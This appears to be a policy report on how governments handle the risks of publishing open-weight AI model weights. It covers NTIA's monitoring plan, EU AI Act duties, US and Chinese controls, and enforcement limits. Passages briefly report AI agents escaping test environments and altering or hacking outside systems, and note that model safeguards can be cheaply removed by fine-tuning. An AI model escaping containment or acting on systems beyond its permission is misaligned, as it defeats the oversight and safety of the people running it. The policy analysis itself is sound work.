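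When NTIA wrote in 2024, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. A US ban on publishing weights would therefore affect fewer of the most capable models than it would have then, and NTIA's warning that the risk would persist if other countries kept publishing has become more important.

### What NTIA meant by monitoring

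NTIA's plan is more demanding than the word "monitor" suggests. It has three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would encourage audits and disclosure, and require them where appropriate. It would set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become public, and publish as many of the results as possible. It would also keep a list of specific risks, each with warning signs, thresholds and possible responses.
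2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would compare the warning signs with the thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", meaning the time between a closed model first showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it.
3. **Act on it.** If a risk crossed its threshold, the government could restrict access to certain models, or intervene somewhere else. It might control dangerous materials, for instance, or support better filters for phishing emails.

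The plan also covers closed models, because NTIA expected open-weight models to gain similar abilities within months or years. Testing the best closed models would therefore give officials advance warning. NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to some of those models. It admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### The evidence that would have justified restriction

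NTIA counted a risk as a reason to restrict weights only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller models and other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases, since restricting a model that people have already downloaded achieves little.

NTIA would then consider intervening if the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits. It gave no number for this, but it did publish a sample decision table for one risk, in which a model helps a domestic attacker make a weapon. The responses depend on how much training the attacker would still need and how easily they could get the materials:

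| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
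| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting access to certain open and closed models, "materials" means controlling the supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security checks when customers adapt closed models through a company's service.

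Suppose testers find that a model lets someone with a relevant master's degree make a weapon from supplies that a specialist company sells without legal restrictions. NTIA's table suggests that the government then consider restricting either that class of model or those supplies. If the supplies are already heavily regulated, the table suggests doing nothing until people with less training can make the weapon.

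Restricting models appears in 11 of the 16 boxes in NTIA's table, but is the only response in just two. NTIA generally preferred several places to intervene, and often expected measures outside the model to work better. It offered the table only to illustrate how officials might reason, and left the actual thresholds to specialists in each type of weapon.

The weakness in this approach is that the government needs evidence about a model before anyone publishes it, but researchers mostly study models that are already available. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious risk might therefore arrive too late. It proposed monitoring closed models for risks and acting before open-weight models reach similar capabilities.

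That remedy works only if the government can act before open-weight developers catch up. NTIA's own inquiry took nine months from the president's order to the finished report. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber skills, so an inquiry of the same length would probably finish after the capability had become public. The government would need to agree on thresholds and legal powers in advance, then use the months before open-weight models catch up to apply them.

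For the cyber models of 2026, for example, NTIA's warning system would have given about four months' notice, from Claude Mythos Preview in April to GLM-5.3 in August. But a US restriction on publishing weights would not have stopped a Chinese company. This is why NTIA thought restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries.

### What the US government has built since

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the government has since built a substantial part of the testing that NTIA proposed. Most of this work takes place at the former US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established as CAISI in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

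The centre's tests of open-weight models are getting faster. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 took a month to appear. Fasano and colleagues date its assessment of GLM-5.3 to 17 September 2026, roughly three weeks after that model's weights came out.

These tests also measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, though results vary by test. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in overall capability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about six months for GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's average for general ability put it at only four. A cautious government would plan around the shortest estimate.

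Other parts of the plan are under way. NIST lists an agreement for the centre to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, and a research partnership with the non-profit OpenMined. The centre has also drafted a guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do. NTIA's sample table relies on this measurement, and the Johns Hopkins commenters found it missing. The public can comment on the draft guide until 22 February 2027.

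The largest gap in the centre's listed work is the lack of public risk thresholds with a planned response to each. Officials may have private thresholds, but developers cannot plan around those and outsiders cannot check whether the government follows them. Without thresholds, the government can show that an open-weight model has become more dangerous and still have no agreed point at which to act.

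Responsibility for the work may also be moving. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration plans to transfer three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. The move could bring test results closer to people with the power to act on them, but it could also take experienced staff away from testing.

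### International reviews of the evidence

The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published *AI Openness: A Primer for Policymakers* in August 2025. The primer is meant to help governments understand the choices and does not recommend a single policy. A summary on the OECD's website, *AI openness*, gives its main findings.

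By April 2025, more than half of the foundation models in an OECD database of commercially available models were open-weight, with developers in the United States, China and France leading. Each model counts once regardless of how many people use it, so the figure doesn't measure usage.

The OECD lists benefits similar to those NTIA lists. It says some risks are already real, such as intimate images made without consent, while the evidence for biological and chemical misuse is limited. It also warns that publishing a model's weights could expose any private or copyrighted material the model has memorised.

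Like NTIA, the OECD's contributors favour asking what a release adds to existing risks, and they note that the answer can differ between countries and industries. They repeat the "boiling frog" warning and therefore want this comparison to be one part of a broader risk assessment. They set no level of risk at which a developer should keep the weights private.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not recommend particular policies either. It says that open weights help researchers and people with fewer resources, and that developers lose control of the weights they release. Governments that accept both points could still reasonably choose different policies, because they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

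### The UK AI Security Institute's list of measures

UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, is more practical. Technical staff at the government research institute wrote the post, drawing on published studies and their own experiments. They rate a range of safety measures but describe the ratings as their best guesses.

They conclude that no current method guarantees safety, though several together can reduce the risk. They consider two measures especially important:

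- **Choosing the training data carefully.** In research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found that removing harmful material before training was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added later. The model's other abilities did not suffer significantly.
- **Full-access audits.** UK AISI calls worst-case tests, in which auditors fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, a crucial step for open-weight releases.

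Filtering the training data makes a dangerous version of the model harder to build, and an audit tests whether it is hard enough. But filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that considers open release only afterwards has missed the chance to filter.

The filtering result deserves some caution because the institute helped to produce it. But Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in separate work, and people can easily undo the defences that developers add later.

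Some of the remaining measures still help once the weights are public. Content filters released with the model can prevent accidents, and downstream developers can build on them. Watermarks in the weights can help investigators trace a model, although a determined person can get around them.

A developer can also stop offering a dangerous model for download and replace it with a safer one. This slows the spread of copies, and a better replacement gives people less reason to keep using the old model. That should work reasonably well for businesses, which usually want the best model available, but it will do little to stop someone who wants the old model because it is dangerous.

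UK AISI also lists staged release and withholding the weights of high-risk systems. Its staff call withholding weights "a strong defence" against many risks, but they don't define "high-risk" or say who should decide. They also offer an example checklist that developers can use to summarise how they managed the risks of a release. Completing it is voluntary, but a completed checklist would be more informative than many model cards because readers could see which measures the developer had skipped.

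### NIST on monitoring deployed systems

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organisations keep track of AI systems already in use. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They did this mainly because tests before release cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use.

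They divide monitoring into six questions:

- Does the system still work as intended?
- Does the service stay available and consistent?
- Can people understand it, and is its output good?
- Is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Does it comply with the relevant rules?
- Does it have good or bad effects on a large scale?

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can answer the first five questions at least as well as it could with a closed model, because it controls the whole system and can keep complete logs. The model's developer cannot see the system or its logs. If the same dangerous error appeared in a hundred hospitals, each might treat it as a local fault, and nobody would notice the pattern unless the hospitals shared their records. Rao and colleagues identify poor sharing of information about incidents, data and model components as an obstacle to every kind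 of monitoring.

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more narrowly than NTIA, which wanted the government to watch the whole range of models and their effects on society. They study individual systems and deliberately exclude how models spread and wider economic trends. Their guidance can therefore help an honest organisation run an open-weight model safely, but it can't help a government find out who has copies or what people have done to them. The guidance mostly describes problems and open questions, including who should do the monitoring and how often. The workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.

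### Formal standards and the positions compared

Formal standards offer less guidance on open weights. ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI and has no separate requirements for publishing weights. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on standards supporting the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. A company can therefore follow a recognised standard for managing AI and still have to decide for itself whether a model is safe to publish.

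The official bodies agree more about disclosure and testing than about restriction. Those that accept withholding weights describe the threshold in words, and none gives a test score or a level of risk that a developer could apply directly:

| Body | Disclosure | Testing before release | Restricting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Favours it, and would make it compulsory where appropriate | Yes, for models that meet criteria set by the government | Accepts it if the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits |
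| OECD | Treats transparency as a major benefit of open weights | Wants a broad risk assessment to inform the decision to release | Leaves the choice to governments and developers, with no threshold |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Summarises the evidence without recommending a policy | Summarises the evidence without recommending a policy | Sets no threshold |
| UK AISI | Favours detailed documentation | Yes, with full access and deliberate harmful fine-tuning | Accepts it for "high-risk" systems, without defining them |
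| NIST, in the review by Rao and colleagues | Identifies poor information sharing as a problem | Considers it valuable but not sufficient | Does not address it |

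## What governments require and exempt

Official advice left developers to decide whether to publish weights, and most government rules made since do the same. The European Union imposes binding duties, with an exemption for open-source models below a certain level of capability. The US federal government reviews advanced models only if developers volunteer them, though California requires some developers to publish safety information. China supports open releases but proposed new export controls in October 2026.

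### The EU's duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. As a rough guide, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video.

The duties fall on the model's "provider", normally the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. Offering a download counts, even if the company is based elsewhere. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* together give this picture:

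| Duty | Most models | Qualifying open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
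| Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify as open source, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and cannot charge for the model. Many open-weight models would not meet these conditions. Kimi K3 probably would not, because large companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell access to it.

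The conditions don't require developers to release the training data or training code, so a model could count as open source under the Act and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. The French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition "minimalist" because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to reproduce the model.

An open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's preamble. This is one reason open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

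The Act has separate exemptions for AI models and for the finished systems built on them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or fall under the Act's transparency rules for certain systems. A company that builds a high-risk medical product on an exempt model therefore still has duties under the Act, but no right to documentation from the model's developer.

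### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", meaning it is as capable as the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security or society across the EU. According to Recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse such a model from the rules.

The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Researchers commonly estimate this figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. Using the developers' own figures for three open-weight models:

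| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1 405B is well over the training-compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out, yet it used only about a third of the threshold amount, so training compute is only a rough guide to ability. OPEN-1B, whose training outsiders can replay, falls below even the 10²³ guideline.

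The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it, and can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

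Developers usually know before training ends how much computing power a model will use, so the Commission should hear about the largest models before anyone can download them. It may learn about efficient smaller models only after their release. It can still designate those models and impose duties on their developers, but nobody can recall the released weights. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release either kind of model.

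The extra duties do not all suit open-weight models equally well. A developer can evaluate a model and reduce its risks before release, and OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss show roughly how. Protecting the weights from theft also makes sense until release, since a leak would put the model out before the checks were finished, as happened with Stable Diffusion. Incident reporting works least well, because developers learn little about what happens on private copies.

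### Who answers for a modified model

People who fine-tune a model do not normally become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3. Even then, the new provider has to document only its own changes and any new training data.

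The high threshold exempts almost everyone who has uploaded one of Hugging Face's two million models, most of whom have done nothing risky. But it also exempts the modifications that matter most for misuse. Someone can strip a model's safeguards in minutes for tens of dollars, using far less than a third of the computing power of the original training. Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploit score through later training alone, and an outside company that did the same with modest computing power would not become a provider either.

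Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because it would add paperwork for many harmless projects, and someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime would ignore it. The rule could instead depend on what a modification does, so that a company publishing a version with the safeguards removed would have duties even if the modification fell below the threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

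### The objection to the exemption

Exempting open-weight models from documentation requirements seems odd, since their supporters usually promise transparency. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) objects to exemptions more broadly, arguing that being open source does not make generative AI legal or ethical, and that developers seek exemptions using unsupported claims about democratisation and innovation.

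The objection is strongest for companies that build on a model. Without the exemption, the developer would have to tell them where its training and test data came from and how it chose that data. The companies can't learn this from the weights, and model cards often leave it out.

There are several replies:

- The technical documentation goes to the authorities when they ask for it, and not to the public. Lifting that duty takes nothing away from outside researchers.
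- Anyone can test a model with public weights, so some of the documentation would repeat what people can find out for themselves.
- Open-source developers still have to cooperate with the Commission, because the exemption doesn't cover that duty.
- Universities and volunteers often have no legal staff. Some of them might stop publishing models if they had to produce and update two sets of documents.
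- The most capable models get no exemption.

These replies justify the first part of the exemption better than the second. The Act can reasonably excuse small developers from preparing files that a regulator may never request. But downstream companies need information about a model's data and testing no matter how they obtained the model, and a developer that has already run the tests could publish the results with little extra work. The Act could have kept a short version of the duty to provide this information for open-source models.

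The training summary partly makes up for the loss, and it is a real change for many developers, who disclose less about training data than about any other subject. But providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Qwen 3, which came out in April 2025.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the Commission offered to help developers comply instead of punishing them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. For a provider with €200 million in turnover, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million.

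The best-known cases so far involve closed models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission would also have less power over open-weight models before release, when intervention could do the most good.

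An open-weight case would be harder to resolve, because the Commission could stop the developer from offering the model but could not shut down existing copies. Fines may deter companies with customers or assets in the EU, but a foreign laboratory with neither could refuse to pay.

### US federal policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights. It called for a supportive environment for open models, including better access to computing power for startups and researchers. It also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

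A year later, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set out the testing programme. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber skills and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as covered.

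The order does not mention open weights, but it bars using this part to create a compulsory licence or approval for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

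A thirty-day review would be quite useful for an open-weight model. That is about as long as the government's testing centre has needed to assess recent such models, and longer than Moonshot waited with Kimi K3 or Z.ai with GLM-5.3. The review would also matter more than for a closed model, because the developer could still change its mind about releasing the weights.

The White House finished the framework in August without publishing it, so what people know comes from leaks and briefings:

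- **4 August.** Officials showed the framework to large AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.
- **5 August.** Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, confirmed the exemption through three people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it as covering open-weight models made by US companies. But officials had also told the companies that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.
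- **13 August.** PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report by WIRED that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reach frontier-level capability.
- **13 October.** The framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

The reported change would fit the evidence better than the original exemption, since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber skills. But no public decision had confirmed it by mid-October, two months after the WIRED report.

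Secrecy also makes the framework less useful, because developers need the definition of a covered model to know whether to ask for a review. Keeping the test questions classified is sensible, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company planning an open release would therefore know less about the government's expectations than OpenAI or Google.

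### The dispute over exempting open models

The exemption came after Nvidia and others campaigned against restrictions on open models, including through July's industry letter. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign went too far. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse them from safety reviews.

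His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During cyber tests, version 1.1 reached the internet because the outside testing company had misconfigured the test, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. That version is closed, but Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which could then have skipped the government's review under the August exemption. Publishing the weights would have reduced the scrutiny of a very similar model, even though mistakes are harder to correct once weights are public.

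Opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning the models. They can, but developers of closed models can at least watch for it. A better answer is that reviewers can test the worst case by removing the safeguards first.

A review would still have limited use unless someone could act on a bad result. MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews compulsory and ban models that fail. Any such law would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

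The framework also does little about Chinese models, whose developers have no obvious reason to volunteer for an American security review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures that US officials have considered. One would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put developers on the Entity List, which would cut them off from American technology unless the supplier had a licence. By mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

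### California's transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, treats open and closed models alike. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training they do. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for other people to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. When a covered developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that lists the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

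Open-weight developers can meet these duties as easily as closed ones, because the duties concern publishing information at or before release. An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they control. Open-weight developers objected strongly, partly because they cannot shut down other people's copies.

The 2025 law's main weakness is its limited reach. By the estimates above, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Llama 3.1 405B would meet the threshold, and a Chinese laboratory with little business in California may not be deterred by its penalties. The law also requires disclosure but sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold the weights.

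### China's support for open source and its draft controls

China's government has encouraged open releases while keeping its power to stop them. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as unconditional support, because in the same speech Xi also called for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control.

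Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, notes that the Chinese government could have prevented the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable. The benefits are considerable, since open models have spread Chinese technology around the world, attracted investment, and put pressure on the prices American companies charge. Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve every user themselves.

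He considers several reasons why Beijing might change its mind:

- Dissidents might use open models against the Communist Party. Webster thinks this is unlikely to worry officials much, because they already monitor the internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware.
- Attackers might use a Chinese model against Chinese systems, or cause a disaster abroad that damages China's reputation. He finds this entirely possible.
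- Someone might demonstrate that a model can help to create a dangerous pathogen. Officials could then restrict open releases, or require developers to filter the training data instead.

Webster adds that Chinese officials may feel they have time to react, because American laboratories will probably run into new dangers first. This is reasonable as long as the laboratories recognise and disclose the danger, and the officials act within the few months before a Chinese model catches up.

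Webster asked in August what would happen if a Chinese open model became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Part of the answer came in November, when the Chinese government did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

By then China had proposed formal controls. In July there had been reports of talks on curbing overseas access to Chinese AI, and on 16 October the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it wants to restrict. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would work differently depending on how the technology leaves China:

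| How people abroad get the technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A company deploys a restricted model overseas | Covered |
| Users reach a model through a website, app or API | Not covered |
| The technology is already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| A company exports open-source technology | Simplified licensing |

China's Ministry of Commerce said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

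For open-weight models, the most important question is how the rules treat the first publication of a model's weights. A new model isn't yet public, so the exemption for public technology would not obviously apply. If the simplified licence applies, officials could stop a release before anyone downloads it, which the US framework doesn't allow. Whether this improves safety depends on what officials check. They might approve open releases almost automatically, or refuse them for commercial and political reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

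### Why bans lose force after publication

A restriction on a closed model can work quickly, as the US government showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

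If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same order would have interrupted its own service and left every other copy running.

Export rules have generally exempted published weights for this reason. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded models whose weights were public. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. An article in the legal and policy journal Just Security argues that controls on open models would be easy to get around and could reduce American influence, and that it would be better to match the form of release to each model's risks.

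MacCarthy argues that bans on published weights can be enforced. He points out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which must all obey US law. He says a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would avoid them. He compares such a ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

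The comparison with illegal images is closer than the one with guns, because people can copy files without limit. Removing files from the main sites reduces casual access. But MacCarthy goes too far when he says that people would have to use such services, because anyone with a copy can share it privately or through a foreign site, and a well-funded attacker can buy the hardware. A ban would therefore work best against businesses and amateurs and worst against the skilled attackers who are the strongest reason for one.

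Governments can still act at several points, though each misses something:

| Where a government can act | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Require tests, a waiting period or a licence | Developers in other countries |
| Download sites | Order them to remove a model | Existing copies and foreign sites |
| Cloud companies | Forbid them to run a model, or require them to check customers | Private hardware and foreign providers |
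| Chip sales | Limit who can buy or rent advanced chips | Chips already sold, and models small enough for ordinary computers |
| Government purchasing | Refuse products that use certain models | Everyone who doesn't sell to the government |

The US government has been most active on chips. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules on remote access to advanced American chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia must now identify their end users. Sellers face additional licensing requirements when they supply chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion.

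These rules mainly target training, so they could delay the next Chinese open-weight model but will do little about the ones people already have. Controls on computing power also weaken over time. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, which keeps out most criminals for now, but smaller models soon catch up.

Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so China's government is usually the one best placed to stop a dangerous release. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on narrow technical risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, starting with the AI safety talks the two countries had planned for September. He also proposes making safety reviews a condition of entering the US market for all models, open and closed. Chinese companies with American customers would then have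 a reason to take part, but a company that publishes its weights for free and earns its money elsewhere would not.
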